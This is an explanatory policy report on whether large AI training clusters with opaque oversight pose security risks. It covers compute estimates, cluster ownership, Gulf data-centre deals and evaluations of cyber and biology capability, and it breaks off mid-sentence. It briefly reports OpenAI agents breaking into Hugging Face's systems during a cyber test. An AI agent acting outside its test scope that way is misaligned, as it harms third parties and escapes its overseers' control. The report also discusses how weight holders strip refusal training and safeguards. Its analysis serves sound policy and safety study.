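# Dual-use risk of large AI training clusters where oversight is opaque

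## The claim, its origin and what it assumes

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised computer chips, at one site or at closely linked sites, networked to build a single AI model together. Companies build clusters mainly to make commercial products such as chatbots and coding assistants. The same machines could produce a model that helps its user break into computer networks, develop weapons or plan military operations. Since about 2024, some writers on security policy have worried about very large clusters in countries where outsiders can see and check little. Those who hold the strongest version of this view rank such clusters with nuclear, biological and chemical technology as a danger to national security.

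In that strong version the claim is a chain of four links, and all of them have to hold:

1. A cluster at frontier scale, meaning one with enough computing power to train a model comparable to the strongest of its time, yields dangerous capability.
2. The cluster can turn from civil to harmful use with little visible change.
3. Weak oversight lets that turn go unnoticed, or lets it go ahead because nobody is able to stop it.
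4. The possible harm is of the same order as the harm from other technologies that states control tightly.

A chain like this is less certain than it feels. If, for illustration, each of the four links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Concern may still be warranted if a link fails. A cluster whose worst product could do serious harm, though far less than a nuclear weapon, would still deserve attention, but not the comparison with nuclear weapons.

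The list rests on two assumptions. The first is that the cluster matters. If anyone could download an equally capable model, or train one on smaller, unmonitored machines, guarding the big sites would achieve little. The second, which people tend to take for granted but shouldn't, is that the location matters, so that the same chips would be better monitored somewhere else.

Oversight is opaque when those at risk cannot learn what a cluster does, or cannot trust what they hear about it. How opaque it is depends on who is looking. US officials may know a good deal about a site in Abu Dhabi that US companies help to run, while the public in both countries knows almost nothing. Democracies have opaque sites too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the AI company xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at Colossus,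 its cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight revealed 35 on site.

### Chips, computing power, weights and dual use

The chips in a cluster are processors that do many simple calculations at once, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and, in China, Huawei's Ascend. They differ widely in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

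A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. An H100 chip peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs reach only a fraction of that peak, and engineers call this fraction utilisation. Some laws impose duties on a developer once a training run passes a stated number of FLOP, called a compute threshold.

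Training means feeding data to a model and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay he published after leaving the AI company OpenAI, calls a model "just a large file of numbers on a server". Training may occupy a very large cluster for months, but the resulting file can be copied with a storage drive or a fast connection and run on far fewer chips. A cluster's operator can also switch its chips between training and inference. Aschenbrenner expects inference sites to outgrow training clusters and worries that owners will guard the inference sites less well, although both hold the weights.

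"Dual use" has two meanings, and both apply to AI training clusters. In export control, it covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and officials ask who will receive an item and for what purpose. In research policy, it covers knowledge, and the question is whether to do or publish the work. US life sciences policy, for example, has long singled out "dual use research of concern", which is work whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. A cluster's chips are dual-use goods in the export-control sense. A trained model is closer to a research result, because its developers may not know what it can do until training ends, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out.

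### The Manhattan Project question

The claim's present form comes largely from Aschenbrenner. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms and found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would do the work of AI researchers. Vast numbers of these models could then automate AI research and, in perhaps a year, produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Whoever held those systems would have a decisive military advantage. On this view, the clusters that companies were planning in 2024 were future defence installations, because such systems might well be trained and run on them.

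Aschenbrenner also argued that American permitting and utility rules were pushing developers towards the Middle East, where power and money were easier to get. He asked whether Americans wanted "the infrastructure for the Manhattan Project" under the control of a capricious dictatorship. Dubach quotes a blunter version in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts: "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" Aschenbrenner gave three reasons for answering no. Thieves could take the weights, perhaps for China, and physical access makes some methods of theft much easier. The host government could seize the site and use it to build and run advanced AI itself. Even if neither happened, the unspoken threat would give the host government leverage over the United States, as oil did in the 1970s. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, but putting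 the cluster abroad to building and storing the finished bombs there.

The argument depends heavily on its forecast, as Aschenbrenner partly concedes. He thought stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, would not help China much, and he expected theft to matter once models were far stronger. So the bomb comparison was about future clusters.

His own chapter on security also weakens the case that location matters. He describes the leading American laboratories as barely able to keep out amateur hackers, and he considers the loss of their algorithmic secrets, the know-how behind training, at least as urgent as the loss of weights. Moving a cluster from Abu Dhabi to Texas would not stop those secrets from leaking in San Francisco. He prescribes sites cut off from outside networks, guards on the level of a military base, and constant monitoring of staff. These measures would make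 a cluster harder to steal from, but they would also make it much harder for the public and foreign governments to see what happens inside.

Aschenbrenner is worried about control of the clusters. Opacity plays little part in that worry, because a government that sends soldiers into a data centre does so openly. The broader claim adds the possibility that a host or customer uses a cluster for harm without anyone outside finding out.

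### The agreements of May 2025

A year later the US government took the opposite approach. On 15 May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cover ten square miles and have 5 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity, starting with a 1 GW data centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, was to build the campus, and several US companies were to help operate it. The computing power was for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, which is the passing of chips or access to users excluded by the terms, and the two governments said they would work together to check customers'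 identities.

Saudi Arabia made its own agreement that month, under which Nvidia would supply 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, a new company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

Supporters of such deals expect the Gulf states to put their capital and energy into AI with or without the United States. On this view, a partnership gives Washington some leverage over the result, while a refusal would leave the opening to Chinese suppliers. The deals also have commercial appeal. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in ten countries. How quickly the centre could start running mattered most, and in the United States a year's delay cost about $550 million over the life of the project. The UAE ranked first, taking about 22 months from approval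 to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. Their baseline excludes the war with Iran, and in their scenario of a prolonged war the UAE falls to sixth place.

The announcement addressed only part of Aschenbrenner's worry. US operators and approved customers make quiet misuse by a tenant less likely, but the campus is still within the host state's reach. How binding the promises are depends on export licences and their conditions, including a July 2026 US rule for the UAE.

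### Where the chips stand, and who owns, operates and rents them

Arguments about "a cluster in the UAE" or "China's computing power" often fail to distinguish four parties: the state where the cluster is located, the company that owns the chips, the company, perhaps a different one, that operates the site, and the tenant, who rents the computing power and decides what to run. Each has a different kind of power over the machines. The host state has police, courts, soldiers and usually control of the electricity supply. The owner can sell the chips or refuse to. The operator controls access to the machines and keeps the usage records, and the tenant knows what the job is for.

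The four are often split among different organisations. Amazon owns the cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

The split can also cross borders. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of US export controls, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google, and pointed to Malaysia, where Chinese firms were behind much of a rapid buildout. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, estimates that about a fifth of the computing power available to China is rented from data centres elsewhere. Counting computing power by where the chips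 are, rather than by who trains models on them, would assign that fifth to other countries instead of China.

The claim about risk therefore has to specify what is opaque. A site in Malaysia might be open to its host government while nobody there knows what a tenant is training. A site in Virginia with a Chinese tenant raises the same question about what is being trained, and the site's location does not settle it.

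### Where the large clusters are

Most large AI training clusters are in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share at almost three-quarters as of May 2025 and the European Union's at under 5 per cent. Their figure agrees with Epoch AI's count of cluster performance, which places China second with 15 per cent. A newer estimate, announced in October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and production data to estimate which countries chips have ended up in since 2022. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week* reports yearly values from that work.

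| What the figure counts | Period | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips, by country where they ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Newly supplied computing power | 2025 | about 72% | not given | Banyan Hill |
| Newly supplied computing power | first half of 2026 | 78% | not given | Banyan Hill |

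The 15 and 10 per cent estimates measure different things, so the drop between them is not evidence that China's share fell. The Chinese figures are also the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese values as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and information on Chinese computing is scarce. Customs records miss smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, a range wide enough to leave the country's true share uncertain. Still, no plausible correction would bring China level with the United States.

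Counts of buildings say little here. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the United States 5,427 data centres, more than ten times any other country, but that number takes in ordinary data centres of every sort. The relevant sites are few and very large. Epoch AI's data on the largest sites covers 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 GW for computing equipment, or 19.6 GW with cooling and other overhead. New Carlisle comes first by power, at 1,037 MW. By computing power the leader is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the next four are American as well. (Epoch groups buildings less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them, so a "data centre" in its list is not always one cluster.)

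The list has few large sites outside the United States. DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, is fifth by power at 473 MW. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less capacity than New Carlisle alone.

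The Gulf sites that set off the debate are mostly unbuilt. According to Dubach, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's project there, was planned for the third quarter of 2026. That is 4 per cent of the 5 GW that the two presidents announced. At full size the campus would equal between a quarter and a third of everything on Epoch's present list, depending on whether the 5 GW includes cooling. It would be prudent to treat the 5 GW as an intention. The Federation of American Scientists tracked another Emirati project, at Ajman, by satellite. The developer announced finished steel structures in April 2025, but pictures from that month showed that the foundations were still incomplete.

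The worry about opaque foreign hosts currently concerns mostly planned clusters, rented capacity in South-East Asia, and China, where the known sites are smaller and the information is worst. If scale alone makes a cluster dangerous, most of the danger is now in Indiana, Texas, Tennessee and Georgia, and the questions about oversight apply there first.

### Misuse, loss and accident

"Risk" in this debate covers three different worries, and the four links fit them unequally.

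The claim best fits misuse by the host state or by a tenant. Whoever controls the chips, lawfully or by force, trains or runs a harmful system, and poor oversight keeps others from noticing or stopping it. Each of these steps matters. The obvious remedies are choosing tenants carefully, inspecting what they do and being able to cut off their access.

Theft by a third party works differently, because a thief can copy the weights from a wholly civilian cluster and do the harmful part later on other machines. The cluster's own use never changes, so even perfect knowledge of what its tenants run would not prevent the theft. Some secrecy helps in this case, because a site that publishes its floor plans and security arrangements is easier to rob. Since inspectors want access to information that guards want to protect, anyone demanding "more transparency" has to specify who gets to see what.

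An accident can happen without bad intent if a developer loses control of a system or releases one without understanding what it can do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, and that an AI race led by them would therefore carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. This argument is reasonable for national AI programmes, but it applies less well to a site such as the Abu Dhabi campus, where US companies are to help operate the machines and would probably know of a failure as soon as the host did. Whether they would tell anyone depends on their contracts, US law and how much the news would harm them.

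## How much a cluster can train, and how fast

The first link in the claim depends on what a cluster of a given size can train. One multiplication gives a fair estimate:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Owners seldom publish the number of chips, so outsiders often infer it from a site's electrical power. Peak speed comes from the chip maker's data sheet and depends on the precision of the numbers the chip processes. The H100's 10^15 FLOP per second applies to 16-bit numbers, and the chip is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre figures uses the 8-bit speed to define the H100-equivalent because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

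Utilisation stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it calculates training compute. Slower connections lower the figure. The H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed but worse memory and networking. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for this chip.

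A training run usually lasts a few months. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but developers can't extend them indefinitely, because a run of several years would end with outdated chips and methods. Breakdowns also reduce the time available for training. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes training an Emirati model on up to 4,096 older Nvidia chips. In one day, a cluster of that size accumulates the equivalent of more than 11 years of use on a single chip, so the developers constantly had to find and exclude faulty machines.

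### A 200 MW cluster

A site with 200 MW of power, the size planned for the first part of Stargate UAE, could run about 150,000 H100s, since a server with eight of them draws 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. This estimate doesn't describe an actual training run.

At that rate the cluster would take two days to pass 10^25 FLOP, the size at which European Union law adds duties for developers. It would take about 97 days to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. In September 2026 Grok 4's training run was still the largest on Epoch's public record.

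| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | FLOP per day | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 29 days | 289 days | about 4 years |
| 150,000 (200 MW) | 5.2 × 10^24 | 2 days | 19 days | 97 days |
| 770,000 (1 GW) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 9 hours | 4 days | 19 days |

These times assume that the whole cluster works on one run without interruption. Even the smallest of the three could match GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in about two months. Someone without a cluster could rent the chips. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the largest run in the table would cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1 billion.

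The 1.3 kW covers only the server. By Epoch's usual allowances, other computing equipment and cooling bring the total to between 1.7 and 2 kW per H100. If the 200 MW has to supply the entire site, it supports only 100,000 to 115,000 H100s, and the run takes four to five months instead of 97 days.

Newer chips shorten the training time. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 MW of power for computing equipment, or 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, 200 MW of computing equipment amounts to nearly 250,000 H100-equivalents, and the training time falls from 97 days to 59. Training with 8-bit numbers could then halve that time if utilisation held up. But Amazon's New Carlisle site still draws about 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent, so a recent site isn't necessarily efficient. Estimates of training time based on power alone are therefore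 uncertain by a factor of several.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take the 200 MW cluster about 16 months. Such runs may well have happened already, but the leading developers publish too little for outsiders to calculate their size. When it launched its data-centre database, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Colossus 2 has now. If that trend holds, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would quickly fall behind the frontier. The full 5 GW, if built, would complete a Grok 4-sized run in about four days.

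### Experiments, data and staff

A cluster limits how large a training run can be, but the resulting model may still be mediocre for its size. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other companies had found by experiment.

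Experiments of this kind take up most of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The rest went on tests, synthetic data and models that were never released. If a newcomer with a 200 MW cluster worked in the same proportions, it would need the machines for eleven months to two and a half years of other work in addition to the 97-day run.

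A newcomer who already knew what worked could skip part of this, but it is hard to say how much. MiniMax and Z.ai were both behind the frontier. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that learns from others, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

### What Gulf developers have trained

Gulf developers have trained several large models, which give some idea of how far computing power has limited them. The comparison uses a second way of calculating training compute: multiply the number of parameters (weights) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by about 6 FLOP.

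The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B on about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, using chips rented from Amazon's cloud. Its developers, Almazrouei and colleagues, ranked it among the world's three best language models in 2023, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. They based this ranking mainly on standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Training GPT-4 took five to six times as much compute.

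*K2-V2* (2025), a paper from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, presents a model with 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens across all stages up to fine-tuning, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An earlier K2 with 65 billion parameters took only about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 35 per cent fewer than Meta's Llama 2-70B, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). The university's team found K2-V2 stronger than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and close to the larger Qwen3-235B. Grok 4, released five months earlier, used about 80 times as much compute as K2-V2.

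In two years the compute used to train Abu Dhabi's best-documented models rose by about two-thirds, while that of the largest known training run grew more than twentyfold. Saudi Arabia's national oil company may have used more compute than Abu Dhabi to train its Aramco Metabrain, the only Gulf model among the 33 that Epoch AI had identified by about mid-2025 as using at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for Metabrain is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with low precision. ALLaM, the Saudi family of Arabic-centred models, is not on that list.

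The 200 MW cluster would end Gulf developers' shortage of chips, but they would soon run short of data. The cluster could repeat Falcon-180B's training in 17 hours and K2-V2's in a little over a day. The K2-V2 team chose its training settings for a run limited by data, and its main source of English web text held about 3.5 trillion unique words. Scaling the same design to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with parameters and data increasing in equal proportion, would require around 130 trillion tokens. Developers get round such limits by repeating data, generating it with other models and changing the design, all of which takes skill and more experiments.

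Gulf teams have some of that skill. The Falcon team wrote its own software for splitting the work across chips, because the free software of the time was inadequate, and got good results from a cheap network that gave each chip a quarter of the best available speed. The K2-V2 team relied on foreign models for much of its synthetic data, including models from Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI, but anyone can download those. This record suggests that a large cluster would let these developers train much bigger models soon. Whether those models would match the frontier is an open question.

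The K2-V2 team released the model's weights, training data and full training history, so outsiders know far more about how the team trained it than about the training of any leading American model. A secret project would not appear in this record.

### Getting the same capability from fewer FLOP

As methods improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach a given capability. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that solves hard problems by reasoning at length, was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The earlier Falcon-180B used roughly the same amount but was far less capable. On some tests R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, which may have used ten times as much, though Epoch calls that figure a speculative guess.

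Estimates of the savings vary widely, partly because they measure different things. One way to save compute is to train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is loosely called distillation. In Epoch's comparison, distillation cut the compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and by orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. The savings look smaller across broad sets of skills. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only part of its training method. Epoch guesses that the savings for broad capability are several-fold and probably less than tenfold. Epoch also reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year, but this is a poor guide to training compute because cheaper chips contribute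 to the fall.

A tenfold saving in compute would shrink the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run to 5 × 10^25, which a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would finish in about five months instead of four years. If the danger is that a model reaches some fixed level of skill, such as enough to help someone make a weapon, smaller and smaller clusters will be able to train one, and watching only the largest sites will catch less. The large sites still matter if the danger is that one state pulls ahead of the others, because owners of big clusters can use better methods too. Epoch AI doubts that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can fully make up the difference.

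### Reinforcement learning and training across several sites

The formula fits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, adjusting the model's weights based on the results of its attempts at many problems. Generating the attempts is inference, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, so both ranges are rough. At 10 per cent, the 200 MW cluster would do a quarter of the daily FLOP in the table. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by a group of AI forecasters, projects that developers will shift computing power from pretraining to this later training, synthetic data and automated research. If that is right, it will be harder to infer from total FLOP how long a cluster was busy or how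 capable the model is.

A pretraining run has to stay in one place because its chips must constantly combine their results. Each group of chips works through its own share of the data, and all the groups exchange corrections before the next step. K2-V2's main run took 1.25 million steps, so even a short delay at each step would have added up. The Falcon team found that all its chips had to share one central part of the data centre's network because wider arrangements were unreliable.

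This constraint is loosening. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Thirty such sites would have as many chips as the 200 MW cluster, though probably with lower utilisation. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few big sites unless an agreement forbids large runs, which would give a state that wanted to cheat good reason to spread the work out. Companies short of electricity also have a legitimate reason to split training across sites.

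### Clusters built for inference

A site can still be useful for AI development if its operator promises to use it only to serve customers and not for training. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The median estimate of OpenAI's total at the end of that year is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so each half was several times the size of the 200 MW cluster. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's training expenses for 2025 at $4.1 billion out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses.

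How easily an inference site can switch to a large training run depends on its network. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. These groups can answer text queries efficiently but cannot usefully join a large training run. They could still do much of the other research work, such as running small experiments, generating synthetic data and producing the attempts that reinforcement learning requires. Final training runs are the smaller part of research computing, so a ban on them would leave most of that computing unaffected.

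An inference cluster can also run many copies of a finished model at once. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use, a third of the compute needed to train on it. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time. At 5 per cent utilisation, the 200 MW cluster could in principle produce about 100 million tokens a second with it, enough for 2 million copies each writing 50 tokens a second. This is again only arithmetic, and ignores memory limits and the extra computation that long texts require. The cluster could still run about 200,000 copies of a model with ten times as many active parameters. For Aschenbrenner's scenario of automated AI research, or for any attack that needs many copies working at once, this capacity could matter more than where the model was trained.

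## Civil and dangerous uses of the same computing power

A chip multiplies numbers the same way whether they represent a tumour or a bank's defences. An operator can switch a cluster from civil to harmful work by loading different data or a different model and starting another job. The building, the power supply and most of the software stay the same.

Civil and dangerous uses can often share the same model as well as the same computing power. In June 2026 Anthropic presented two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that had completed a complex research task in gene therapy, which uses modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. HLTH (2026), a health-industry network, reported that this skill could support drug development, but that Anthropic was concerned about well-funded groups using its models for highly risky biological research. The company therefore had an older model,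 Claude Opus 4.8, handle many of the biology and chemistry requests that Fable 5 received.

Commercial providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, screen traffic with separate programs called classifiers, monitor accounts and ban abusers. Anthropic can take these measures because it runs the service. Fable 5's classifiers respond to biology, cyber work and the development of frontier models, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

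Whoever controls both a model's weights and a cluster to run them on can do without classifiers, bans and refusal training. Classifiers and bans are separate from the model, so they can be left out. Refusal training changes the weights, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that anyone who holds the weights can often reverse it easily. Developers themselves make versions that seldom refuse, because refusals would hide what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, gives results for one such version. A state that trained its own model could skip refusal training from the start.

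Tests of dangerous capabilities often run with the safeguards off, so their results show what someone who holds the model's weights could do, which is more than a paying customer could. Most tests also measure what a model can do by itself rather than uplift, which is how much more a person or state can do with an AI system than with the other means available. Uplift is harder to measure because it requires a comparison group that works without the system.

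### Attacks on computer networks

Some of the best independent evidence on cyber attacks comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built. It has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and taking it over completely requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model starts with access to the network and works without human help, up to a limit of 100 million tokens.

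AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and CAISI published the results (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Weights | Reported (2026) | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers | Source |
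|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | April | 16 | none | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | closed | April | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | May | not given | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | closed | May | not given | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | open | July | 11 | none | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | open | July | 17 | 1 of 10 | CAISI |
| Strongest US models | closed | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | CAISI |

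The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Each model had only ten runs, so small differences could easily be due to chance. A model with a 30 per cent success rate has about a 15 per cent chance of finishing at most one run in ten. GPT-5.5 had finished two of ten runs in an earlier test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Opus 4.6, which was released in February and never finished, and the best models by July, which finished six or seven runs out of ten.

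The network is an easy target, though. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. CAISI concludes only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. AISI reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks, measured in expert working time, that the best models can complete at least 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI cannot tell whether the pace has changed permanently.

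OpenAI's findings about its own model go further. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had received it. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

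- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, in February.

OpenAI's main evidence comes from two long trials on widely used software, in which its experts watched for safety but gave no advice. Astra broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspects that this score is too high because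 Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws.

An outside company, Irregular, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

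That result is hard to reconcile with a threshold that requires success against many hardened systems. OpenAI's own expert trials covered one browser and one operating system. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. OpenAI is withholding the product names while the makers repair the flaws, so outsiders can't yet settle the question. Even on the most sceptical reading, Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in real products, and a state that had such a model without its safeguards could exploit them.

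These skills also work outside tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, while taking a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No government directed that attack, so it is weak evidence of how a state would use a cluster. The skills also help defenders, who have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, according to AISI. Whether a flaw is repaired or used for a break-in depends on who finds it.

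### Biology and chemistry

A randomised trial has directly measured how much AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks.

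So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Its designers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74, which would mean success is less likely with AI, to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 per cent. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked within the tasks. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

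The results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

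The gap between the two studies makes exam results a weak guide to danger. On a virology test that OpenAI uses, Astra scored about 56 per cent, while virologists averaged 22 per cent. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own version of the test and found a score of 58 per cent. But models from mid-2025 already beat experts on such tests, and they did little to help the novices in the laboratory.

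The danger could be greater than the trial suggests, because newer models are stronger and people with more practice using AI might get more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case. On the other hand, their participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately. Someone attempting the whole project would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together.

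Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. CB-2 means that it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company's findings in 2026 were as follows:

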